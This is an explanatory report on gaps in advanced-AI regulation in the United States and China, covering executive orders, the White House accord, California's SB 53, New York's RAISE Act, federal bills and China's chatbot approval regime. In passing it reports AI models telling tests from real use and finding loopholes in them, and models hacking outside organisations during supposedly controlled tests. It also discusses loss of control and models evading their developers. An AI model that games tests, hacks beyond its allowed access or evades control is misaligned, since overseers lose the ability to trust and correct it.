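# Regulatory gaps for advanced AI in the United States, China, the European Union and Russia, and the prospects for a global agreement

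## What is a regulatory gap for advanced AI, and why start in the late 2010s?

A regulatory gap for advanced AI is a danger from highly capable artificial intelligence that no binding rule covers, or that is covered only by rules no authority can enforce. In the late 2010s, none of the United States, China, the European Union and Russia had a law aimed at such dangers, and no treaty limited the technology's development. Some of the four have since passed laws, but the technology has advanced faster than the legislation.

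The dangers at issue are large-scale. Cyberattacks are the best documented. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by over 100 independent experts, describes a competition in which an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Several developers also added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The assessment also covers "loss of control", a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The evidence for this risk is thinner and comes from laboratory studies, modelling and theory. When the assessment appeared in February 2026, companies' management of all these risks was still largely voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make parts of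 it a legal duty.

### The main terms

General-purpose AI can perform many tasks, such as writing text, generating images and operating a computer, while narrow AI does one thing, such as playing chess. *Advanced AI* is general-purpose AI at or beyond the current frontier of capability. It includes systems that nobody has built yet, such as a program that could run an entire biology laboratory by itself. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-5 was a frontier model when it came out in August 2025, but newer models had surpassed it by December 2026.

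Because the frontier of AI moves, anyone who wants to regulate it has to decide how to define it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a study by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, defines frontier AI by capability and sets no fixed threshold. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 does set a threshold, defining a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose model that others can adapt to many uses) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, 2026).

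That number measures *training compute*, the count of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second would take about 3,200 years to perform 10²⁶ of them, and ten thousand such chips running at full speed would take a little under four months. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The measure appeals to legislators because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and nobody has to agree on a test of intelligence first.

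An *open-weight model*, such as DeepSeek-V3.2 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a model whose developer publishes its trained parameters (the "weights"), so that anyone can run or alter it. Such models are valuable to researchers and to firms without large budgets. But a developer cannot recall one after release, and users can remove its safeguards more easily and run it where nobody monitors them. In November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) estimated that open-weight models lag the leading closed models by less than a year. If that holds, a dangerous capability that one or two companies control today will be free to download fairly soon.

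*Superintelligence* is hypothetical AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, gives the extreme example of a system "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field" and finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of it (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

In the United States, "superintelligence" now closely resembles an official term with a quite different meaning. On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The new term keeps federal law's existing definition of AI, which is a machine-based system that, for objectives set by people, can make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing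 real or virtual environments. The term therefore doesn't indicate how capable a system is, and it covers programs that recommend films.

The law firm Wiley Rein (2026) notes in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* that statutes and regulations keep their wording until someone amends them. Amendments may follow, since the order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. For now, usage is mixed. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep the term "artificial intelligence", and Giella found both "Super Intelligence" and "AI" on the same State Department web page. A federal document about "Super Intelligence", written as two capitalized words, may therefore concern any AI, while "superintelligence" keeps its older meaning.

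### Four instruments, and who can be punished under each

A rule's effect depends on whom it binds. *Binding law* means statutes and the regulations that agencies issue under them. A developer that breaks such a law can face fines or court orders, and some laws allow individuals to be prosecuted. California's Senate Bill 53 and the EU's AI Act of 2024 are binding law.

Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* entry describes an *executive order* as a directive from the president to officials within the executive branch. Officials who ignore one can lose their jobs, but it usually places no obligations on private companies. It can do so when the president uses powers that Congress has already granted. President Joe Biden's order of October 2023 dealt mainly with federal agencies, but it also required developers of "dual-use foundation models" to submit reports to the government, as Akin Gump's *President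 Biden Issues Long-Awaited Artificial Intelligence (AI) Executive Order* explains.

A later president can undo such an order with a signature. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the Biden order as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. Presidents can also use orders to rule out duties. According to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, Trump's order of June 2026 expressly disclaims any authority to require licences or advance clearance for AI models.

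*Soft law* consists of principles, declarations and pledges that carry no legal penalty. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) covers a separate accord that technology executives signed on the day of the renaming. Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) repeats a headline from the trade paper Deadline that calls the accord a "morally binding" pact. The phrase fits soft law in general, because a company that breaks its word may lose reputation, customers or official goodwill but owes no fine. Soft law has the advantage of speed. Twelve companies published or updated documents in 2025 on how they would manage the risks of more capable models, and legislators can later make such practices compulsory.

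A *treaty* binds only the states that join it, so a state that stays out cannot breach it. Treaties do not normally bind companies directly, so each member state has to pass its own law before its courts can fine a developer. If a member state breaks its promise, the other members can protest, impose sanctions or withdraw from the treaty.

### Four kinds of gap

The clearest kind of regulatory gap is the absence of any rule. For example, US federal law neither pauses advanced AI nor bans superintelligence, though Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to do both in early December 2026.

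More often, a rule exists but its scope or threshold misses the danger. A threshold based on training compute, for example, can miss dangerous models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains have come increasingly from work on models after their initial training and from extra computation while a model is in use. Because training compute excludes computation during use, two models with the same training figure can differ greatly in capability. Distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher", may also produce a capable model with far fewer operations than the teacher needed. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these models, but also many harmless ones. Exemptions can create the same kind of gap. A law that exempts military systems, for instance, does not address their dangers, however strictly it regulates other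 systems.

Weak enforcement is harder to spot because the laws look complete on paper. A regulator may lack staff, penalties, access to the model or a reliable test. Laws that rely on pre-release testing share its weaknesses. Test results do not reliably predict how a model will perform or what risks it will pose in the world, and by early 2026 it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to find loopholes in the tests.

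Qiao and colleagues roughly measured the problem by assessing the readiness of 24 countries from public information up to the end of August 2026. Most did relatively well on institutions and organisation, and worse on technical evaluation, accountability and verification (checking that developers do what they have promised or what the law requires). Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The scores are based on publicly documented arrangements, so actual enforcement could well be poorer than they suggest.

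A gap can also arise when a danger comes from outside the territory where a rule can be enforced. Suppose a company in one country lawfully releases an open-weight model, and a criminal in another downloads it and uses it to attack a hospital in a third. The hospital's government may have an excellent AI law but be unable to enforce it against either the company or the criminal. The same case can involve other gaps, since the model may fall below a compute threshold and the criminal's home state may have no rule at all.

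### Why one country's rules may not suffice

The hospital example is one reason to doubt that a country can protect itself by domestic law alone. Another is that if strict rules make advanced AI costly to develop in one country, a developer can move the work elsewhere, or rivals abroad can carry on and take the lead. The strict country then still faces the danger but has less influence over it, so states that fear falling behind have a reason not to regulate first.

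The strength of this argument depends on how easily frontier development can move to another country. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars and requires specialised staff and large data centres, which take time to relocate. A legislature can also regulate the sale of a product wherever its developer is based, as the EU has done in the AI Act, so a company that moves abroad must still comply if it wants European customers. Companies that would prefer no rules have an incentive to threaten to leave, so the threat alone is weak evidence that they would.

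Rules on sales, however, do little about a model that a foreign developer uses only in-house or supplies only to its own government, and they are hard to apply to one that anybody can download. Partial coverage still helps a lot with ordinary harms, such as faulty products. The case for international rules is strongest for loss of control and biological weapons, because a single uncovered developer might be enough to cause the harm that every other country had legislated against.

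### The late 2010s as a baseline

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, years earlier than many specialists had expected. Governments took notice, and between 2016 and 2019 the United States, China, the European Union and Russia all published AI strategies or plans, which dealt largely with research funding, industry, jobs and ethics. In a 2019 study, Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena counted 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines worldwide, which are soft law at most, and found that 88% of them had appeared after 2016.

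AlphaGo was narrow AI, and so was nearly every other system that officials were considering at the time. Researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind most of today's leading models, only in 2017. ChatGPT, which brought large language models to the general public, followed in November 2022.

A small literature already dealt with far more capable systems. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) argued that people might be unable to control a machine much more intelligent than themselves. Two years later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by researchers from Google, OpenAI and two universities, restated part of that concern as engineering questions, including how to keep a system from meeting its formal objective in ways its designers did not intend. The late 2010s are a useful starting point because governments were paying attention and the control problem had been described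 in print, so ignorance alone cannot explain the gaps that remained.

Legislators in 2018 still had a reasonable case for waiting, because they would have had to write rules for systems that did not yet exist and might well have gotten them wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early risks useless or harmful rules, while waiting for proof leaves societies exposed.

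Waiting has become riskier since then. By the end of 2025, AI systems had solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level and could pass professional licensing exams in law and medicine. As of December 2026, the strongest models often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have settled famous open problems in mathematics. The *Preliminary Report* of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, released in July 2026, warns that current safeguards cannot keep pace with these capabilities, and that governments that wait for clear evidence may get it too late to use it.

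## What did the United States regulate in the late 2010s, and what binds AI developers there now?

In the late 2010s the United States regulated particular uses of AI, such as medical devices and weapons, but no rule applied to building a dangerous general-purpose system. As of December 2026, still no federal statute covers building such systems. The federal government relies on voluntary arrangements with developers, and the main binding duties come from California law and, starting in January 2027, New York law.

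### Federal policy from 2016 to 2020

In October 2016 the Obama White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the executive branch. The Council advised agencies to adapt existing rules where AI changed the risks of a product, and to consider the risks AI might reduce as well as those it might add. It also reported that people who had sent in comments broadly agreed that sweeping rules for AI research or use would be unwise for the time being.

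The Council expected AI with human-level abilities in all areas to be at least decades away, and concluded that fears of superintelligence should have little effect on current policy. It also asked companies to keep the government informed about approaching milestones, though they had no duty to comply. That request was the government's main chance of early warning if the forecast proved wrong.

In December 2017 a bipartisan group in Congress introduced the FUTURE of AI Act. The bill defined artificial general intelligence as a notional future system at least as advanced as a person across cognitive, emotional and social behaviour. Its practical effect would have been modest, mainly the creation of an advisory committee in the Commerce Department. Neither chamber voted on it.

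The Export Control Reform Act, which became law in August 2018, directed the executive branch to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security and to control their export. That November, the Commerce Department asked for comments on 14 candidate categories, including AI and machine learning. The first AI control that followed, in January 2020, covered only certain software for analysing geospatial images. The act is now a legal basis for the controls on AI chips. Because export controls determine who abroad may obtain a technology, the act did not limit what an American company could build at home.

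President Trump's Executive Order 13859 of February 2019 told agencies to prioritise AI research and to open more federal data and computing power to researchers. It also asked the White House budget office for guidance on regulation. The draft guidance, published in January 2020, set out ten principles and told agencies to avoid steps that "needlessly hamper AI innovation and growth". The final version, issued in November 2020, covered only narrow AI. It expressly excluded systems that could match people across many fields or improve their own general abilities, a category close to advanced AI.

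Existing regulators dealt with AI in their own sectors. In April 2018 the Food and Drug Administration allowed the sale of IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the image. The road-safety agency could order the recall of an unsafe self-driving car. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, required that autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also required senior officials to review some types before development.

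All of these rules applied to particular uses of AI. In 2018, a company could train a general-purpose model without getting a permit, notifying anyone or testing the model for dangerous abilities. The law on negligence, defective products and computer crime still applied, but mostly after someone was harmed.

### The reporting duty of 2023 and its repeal

The federal government first sought voluntary commitments. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models), promised the Biden administration that they would test their products internally and externally before release. Eight more companies joined that September.

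Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), followed on October 30, 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that lets the president demand information from industry, to require reports from companies. Developers had to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations, how they protected the resulting weights, and the results of their tests for dangerous abilities. The threshold was 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

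The order was useful because it gave officials notice of what was coming, which was roughly what the 2016 report had asked industry to provide voluntarily. It did not allow them to stop a training run or a release. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which directed agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI.

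Congress passed an AI statute in 2025, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which prohibits publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images, and requires platforms to remove them. It does not address the large-scale dangers of frontier models.

### Executive Order 14409 and early access to models

In the spring of 2026 the administration moved partly back towards oversight, after reports that new models could find and exploit software flaws at scale. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) reports that the White House pulled an earlier version of the order after technology leaders had already gathered for the signing ceremony. According to Tom's Hardware, the government would have asked for 90 days of access to new models under that draft, and will ask for up to 30 days under the version Trump signed on June 2.

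The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of Executive Order 14409, sets out the procedure, which begins with a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. The order gave several departments, including the Treasury and the Pentagon, 60 days to develop the benchmark and choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US signals intelligence, decides whether a model has reached that threshold.

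A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". They choose those partners together, to give defenders of critical infrastructure early access to the model. The order also sets up a clearinghouse where agencies and companies can share newly found software flaws and coordinate repairs.

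Review is voluntary for developers. Section 3(c) of the order denies officials licensing powers, so they cannot use the order to make review compulsory, though Congress still could by statute. TechTarget asks whether review will be voluntary in practice for companies that work for federal agencies or are bidding for government contracts. Such a company may well feel unable to refuse, though that would give the government influence only over firms that want its business.

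The designation is also narrow. It depends on cyber capabilities, so a model that could help a novice make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. Because the benchmarking is classified, outsiders can't easily check whether the threshold is sensible or whether the government applies it consistently.

The order's criminal provisions leave another gap. They direct the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, mainly under existing hacking law. Most offences under that law require a person to have acted knowingly or intentionally, so the law is hard to apply when a model breaks into a system its developer never meant it to access.

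### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all admitted in 2026 that their programs had hacked outside organisations during what were supposed to be controlled tests, according to the AFP explainer *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (New Vision, 2026). The administration responded with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and technology executives signed on September 29.

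Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposed the accord and circulated the draft, according to reports collected in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, the chipmaker Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX. Executives from Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed on the text, but their companies did not sign. An industry that writes its own terms is unlikely to choose burdensome ones, although Zuckerberg called the document a start and said it was not the only thing the companies would ever do.

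The text, which is under 400 words long, calls for each company to have internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, so that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses them independently, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, a Reuters report, describes these layers in detail. Because the controls apply during training, the accord also covers unreleased models, which many product rules do not.

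The original text had no dates, but on December 3 the administration's AI task force met the six companies and announced some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies only "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by the same day to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline to finish their work, so a company could meet all the December deadlines before anyone outside it has examined a model.

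The accord sets no penalty for a company that does not comply. The French lawyer Eric Barbry asked AFP who would punish such a company, and said an audit would not stop incidents like those of the summer. Musk, one of the signatories, said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework".

Still, breaking the accord could have consequences. Barbry also thinks that such codes "cannot simply be brushed aside" while calls for regulation are growing. The Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers, might treat a broken public pledge as deception, though enforcement would be slow and uncertain. The accord's final paragraph says it may make sense over time to turn its steps into laws or regulations. Trump said in September that he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety.

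### California and New York

The states have gone further. In 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers to test the largest models for catastrophic risks and to be able to shut them down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A year later he signed a lighter law, Senate Bill 53, which relies mainly on disclosure.

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines these as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model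 that helps with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

The company must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and notify the state's emergency office of critical safety incidents. About every three months, it must send that office a summary of its assessments of the risks from using its own models internally. Very few rules anywhere cover internal use. The law also bars retaliation against employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks.

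The law lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable. California cannot approve or block a release, but it can fine a large developer for not following its own published framework. The state can therefore enforce a company's voluntary commitments under the White House accord if the company writes them into that framework.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December only after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the prohibition, cut the fines and brought the rest close to California's law.

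| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Compute threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue threshold for the full duties | More than $500 million a year | More than $500 million a year |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
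| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Enforcement | Attorney General | Attorney General, with a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services |

California's maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, and trivial for the largest developers. The laws are likely to work mainly through publicity, whistleblowers and the risk that a company's own documents will be used against it in a later lawsuit. Their compute threshold can also miss capable models made by distillation.

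### Can Washington override the states?

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, which lawyers call preemption. In May 2025, Republicans in the House of Representatives added a ten-year ban on state AI laws to a tax and spending bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

In December 2025, Trump tried to get a similar result without Congress by issuing Executive Order 14365. It directs federal agencies to find state AI laws that conflict with national policy, challenge them in court and make some federal funding conditional on states' compliance. The order exempts state laws on child safety, data-centre infrastructure and state governments' own purchasing.

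An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so SB 53 binds developers until a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it, as will the RAISE Act once it takes effect. The federal government can argue in court that such laws burden interstate commerce, but that argument became harder in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork sales even though most of its costs fell on farmers in other states. The government could also argue that compulsory safety reports violate companies' freedom of speech. Courts usually accept requirements to disclose plain facts about a product, but it is less settled whether a state can require companies to publish opinions about catastrophic risk. The threat to funding may be more effective, since it could deter a state from passing new laws even if the administration would lose in court.

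Companies have a legitimate complaint about fifty sets of state rules, but the problem has so far been limited for frontier developers because New York deliberately copied much of California's law.

### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

Only Congress can settle the preemption question permanently. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a broad discussion draft that would have suspended state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). One safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that in July the sponsors took out the frontier AI provisions and introduced them separately.

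The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is the main frontier AI bill before Congress. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes requirements that increase with the developer's size and include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. The audits would go beyond what California and New York require. In exchange, the bill would override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

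In October Politico published a draft of a rival bill, which Anthropic had been circulating confidentially in Congress. It also requires outside evaluation and overrides the same state laws. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) compares the two bills and finds Anthropic's much weaker. The FRONTIER Act would require evaluators to have a licence and meet standards, while Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Anthropic's draft would also let developers pay their evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects that auditors would then compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

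The sharpest dispute is over the government's power to block a model. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators and would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public.

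Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model for catastrophic risk, so Calvin believes it would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. The draft also requires the risk to be imminent, and because pre-release tests are so unreliable, the department might be unable to prove this until the harm had begun.

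One argument for the court's role is that a government able to block a model on its own could use that power to punish a company it dislikes. Anthropic has reason to worry about this because the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk in 2026 in a dispute over military uses of its models. Hashim acknowledges this background but regards the draft as the company's attempt to protect itself. He also thinks the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research.

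Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, responded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He added that the draft leaves out some things Anthropic would like to see in law, partly because ideas such as chief executive Dario Amodei's proposal to pace AI development were too new to have been put into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026), who reproduces the statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that a company's opening offer shows what it would settle for.

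### The argument over binding rules

The administration's case is mainly about speed and competition. Executive Order 14409 attributes America's lead in AI to its talent and to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". When the White House presented the accord, the vice president also defended working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Voluntary arrangements are also quick. The accord's first deadlines fall three months after its signature, while SB 53 took effect more than a year after Newsom vetoed its predecessor. A statute that fixed technical requirements in 2026 might be obsolete by 2028.

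Critics reply that the companies that most need rules, those behind their rivals or short of money, have the strongest reason to ignore voluntary ones. Microsoft and Amazon have made no commitments under the accord, and a new developer would not have to make any either. The risk of obsolescence is a good reason not to write technical standards into a statute, but Congress can instead let an agency update them. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, makes this point in criticising Anthropic's draft, which would override many state laws without giving any federal agency the power to adapt the rules.

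There is little evidence on how much binding rules would burden AI developers. SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the leading Californian companies have continued to release stronger models throughout the year. This is evidence against the claim that any binding rule would cripple the industry. But SB 53 mainly requires documents, so its effects are a poor indication of how much licensing or a power to block releases would burden developers.

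## What did China regulate in the late 2010s, and what binds AI developers there now?

In the late 2010s China had a national plan to lead the world in AI and two sets of ethical principles, but no binding rule on dangerous general-purpose systems. Since 2022 its regulators have issued binding rules on AI services for the public, and a company must now pass a government review before launching a chatbot. As of December 2026, these rules mostly concern what AI services produce and how providers treat users. Officials address loss of control and other large-scale dangers mainly through voluntary standards and guidelines.

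### Plans and principles, 2017 to 2019

China's cabinet, the State Council, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. According to the summary in China Justice Observer's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), the plan aimed for China to keep pace with the world's advanced level by 2020, achieve a significant breakthrough in basic theory by 2025 and generally lead the world by 2030. ChinAI Archive's *The Plan* lists targets for core industry output of 150 billion yuan in 2020 (about $22 billion at the time) and 400 billion yuan in 2025.

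The plan also set a schedule for law and ethics. The State Council wanted the first ethical norms and regulations in some areas by 2020, an initial system of AI laws and the ability to assess and control AI's safety risks by 2025, and a more complete system of laws by 2030. The plan directed officials to focus on employment in the near term and social ethics in the long term. It called for AI to stay "safe and controllable", but did not discuss how a system might escape control. Ministries and provinces had to carry out the plan, but it placed no duties on developers.

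The Cybersecurity Law, binding since June 2017, required companies that run online services to secure their networks, verify many users' identities and stop the spread of prohibited information, but it did not mention AI. In November 2018 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and the police ministry added a rule on services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. Providers had to assess the security of these services and report the results. The rule was meant for social media and similar services, but it later became part of the legal basis for reviewing chatbots.

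The 2019 principles dealt more with advanced AI. In May the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, released the Beijing AI Principles with several universities and companies. Packt Hub's *Following EU, China releases AI Principles* (2019) describes 15 points on research, use, governance and long-term planning. The one on long-term planning encouraged continuous research into the risks of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence.

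In June a government-appointed body, the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee, published *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a set of eight principles for the whole country. The last principle calls for work to "anticipate potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI". Both documents were soft law. By 2019, therefore, Chinese institutions had raised the problem of far more capable AI in writing, but only as a subject for research.

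### The binding rules since 2022

The CAC, often with other ministries, has regulated AI one application at a time. Latham & Watkins' *China introduces rules for AI companion* lists the first three sets of rules in the table below.

| In force from | Subject | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Recommendation algorithms | File influential algorithms with the CAC and let users turn off personalised recommendations |
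| January 2023 | Synthetic media | Label deepfakes and verify users' identities |
| August 2023 | Generative AI services | Use lawful training data, prevent prohibited content and assess the security of influential services |
| September 2025 | AI-generated content | Add visible labels, and hidden ones in the file's metadata |
| January 2026 | Cybersecurity Law, as amended | Existing network security duties, with higher fines |
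| July 2026 | Human-like AI services | Protect users, especially minors, from emotional harm |

This approach is fast because the CAC can issue such rules without a legislative vote. It published its draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT came out. But the CAC can set only modest penalties on its own, and heavier ones must come from statutes.

The Cybersecurity Law is one of those statutes. Amendments of January 2026 raised the maximum fine to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for breaches with especially serious consequences, such as the loss of critical infrastructure's main functions. They also added an article on AI that commits the state to support research and computing infrastructure, improve ethical norms and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article is addressed to the government and gives developers no specific new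 duty.

The CAC and four other departments issued final rules on human-like AI on April 10, 2026, following a draft in December 2025. The rules cover services offered to the public that simulate human personality and provide sustained emotional interaction (Jiang, 2026, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*). Such services may not generate content for minors that could encourage unsafe behaviour or trigger extreme emotional responses (Macau Post Daily, 2026, *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors*). These harms are real, but they are separate from the risk that a model could hack or help make weapons.

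### How a chatbot gets approved

Suppose a company in Shanghai wants to offer the public a chatbot built on a model it trained itself. The company has to complete two procedures, because regulators treat most general-purpose chatbots as able to influence public opinion.

Algorithm filing is the simpler one. The company submits its name, the type and purpose of the algorithm, and a self-assessment report through the CAC's online registry. The formal deadline is ten working days after the service starts, and the CAC has 30 working days to register a complete application.

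The security assessment is much more demanding. Companies follow a standard from TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards. TC260 published it as a technical document in February 2024, and it became a national standard in 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups: prohibited content, discrimination, commercial violations, infringements of other people's rights, and unreliability in specialised uses. The assessment starts with the training data. The company must inspect at least 4,000 randomly chosen items by hand and find at least 96% of them acceptable. It may not use a source if more than 5% of its material is illegal or harmful.

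The company then tests the chatbot's answers using a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The company also needs a set of at least 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse to answer and another of at least 500 that it should answer. The chatbot must refuse at least 95% of the questions sampled from the first set and at most 5% of those sampled from the second. The second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a company cannot pass simply by making its chatbot refuse to discuss politics.

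The company sends its assessment, test questions and list of blocked keywords to the provincial branch of the CAC. Officials can test the chatbot themselves before they forward the application to the national office. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed this process. Regulators call it a "filing", but it works much like a licence because a company that launches without completing it risks having to shut the service down. A company that builds on a model that has already passed can usually complete a shorter local registration instead.

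If the chatbot fails, the CAC can withhold the filing until the company fixes the problem. After launch, a provider that discovers illegal output has to stop and remove it, correct the model (for example by further training) and report the matter. Inspectors can require the company to explain its training data and algorithms. They can issue a warning, order corrections or suspend the service, and they can impose fines under other laws. In 2024 officials in Chongqing ordered an AI writing website to suspend its generation function for 15 days after it produced prohibited content.

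China regularly enforces its AI rules. In the first phase of a 2025 campaign against AI misuse, the CAC acted against more than 3,500 AI products. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement intensified again in 2026, driven by the labelling requirements and new rules for particular sectors. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the CAC sanctioned the apps Jianying and Jimeng AI for labelling violations. Both belong to ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, so the CAC sanctions large companies too.

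Victims can also sue. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, describes a Supreme People's Court opinion under which a provider of generative AI software is liable only if it was at fault. According to the court's official commentary, developers and providers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous. This gives companies a reason to take precautions with AI agents, though lawsuits usually come after the harm, as in the United States.

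### Internal models and open weights

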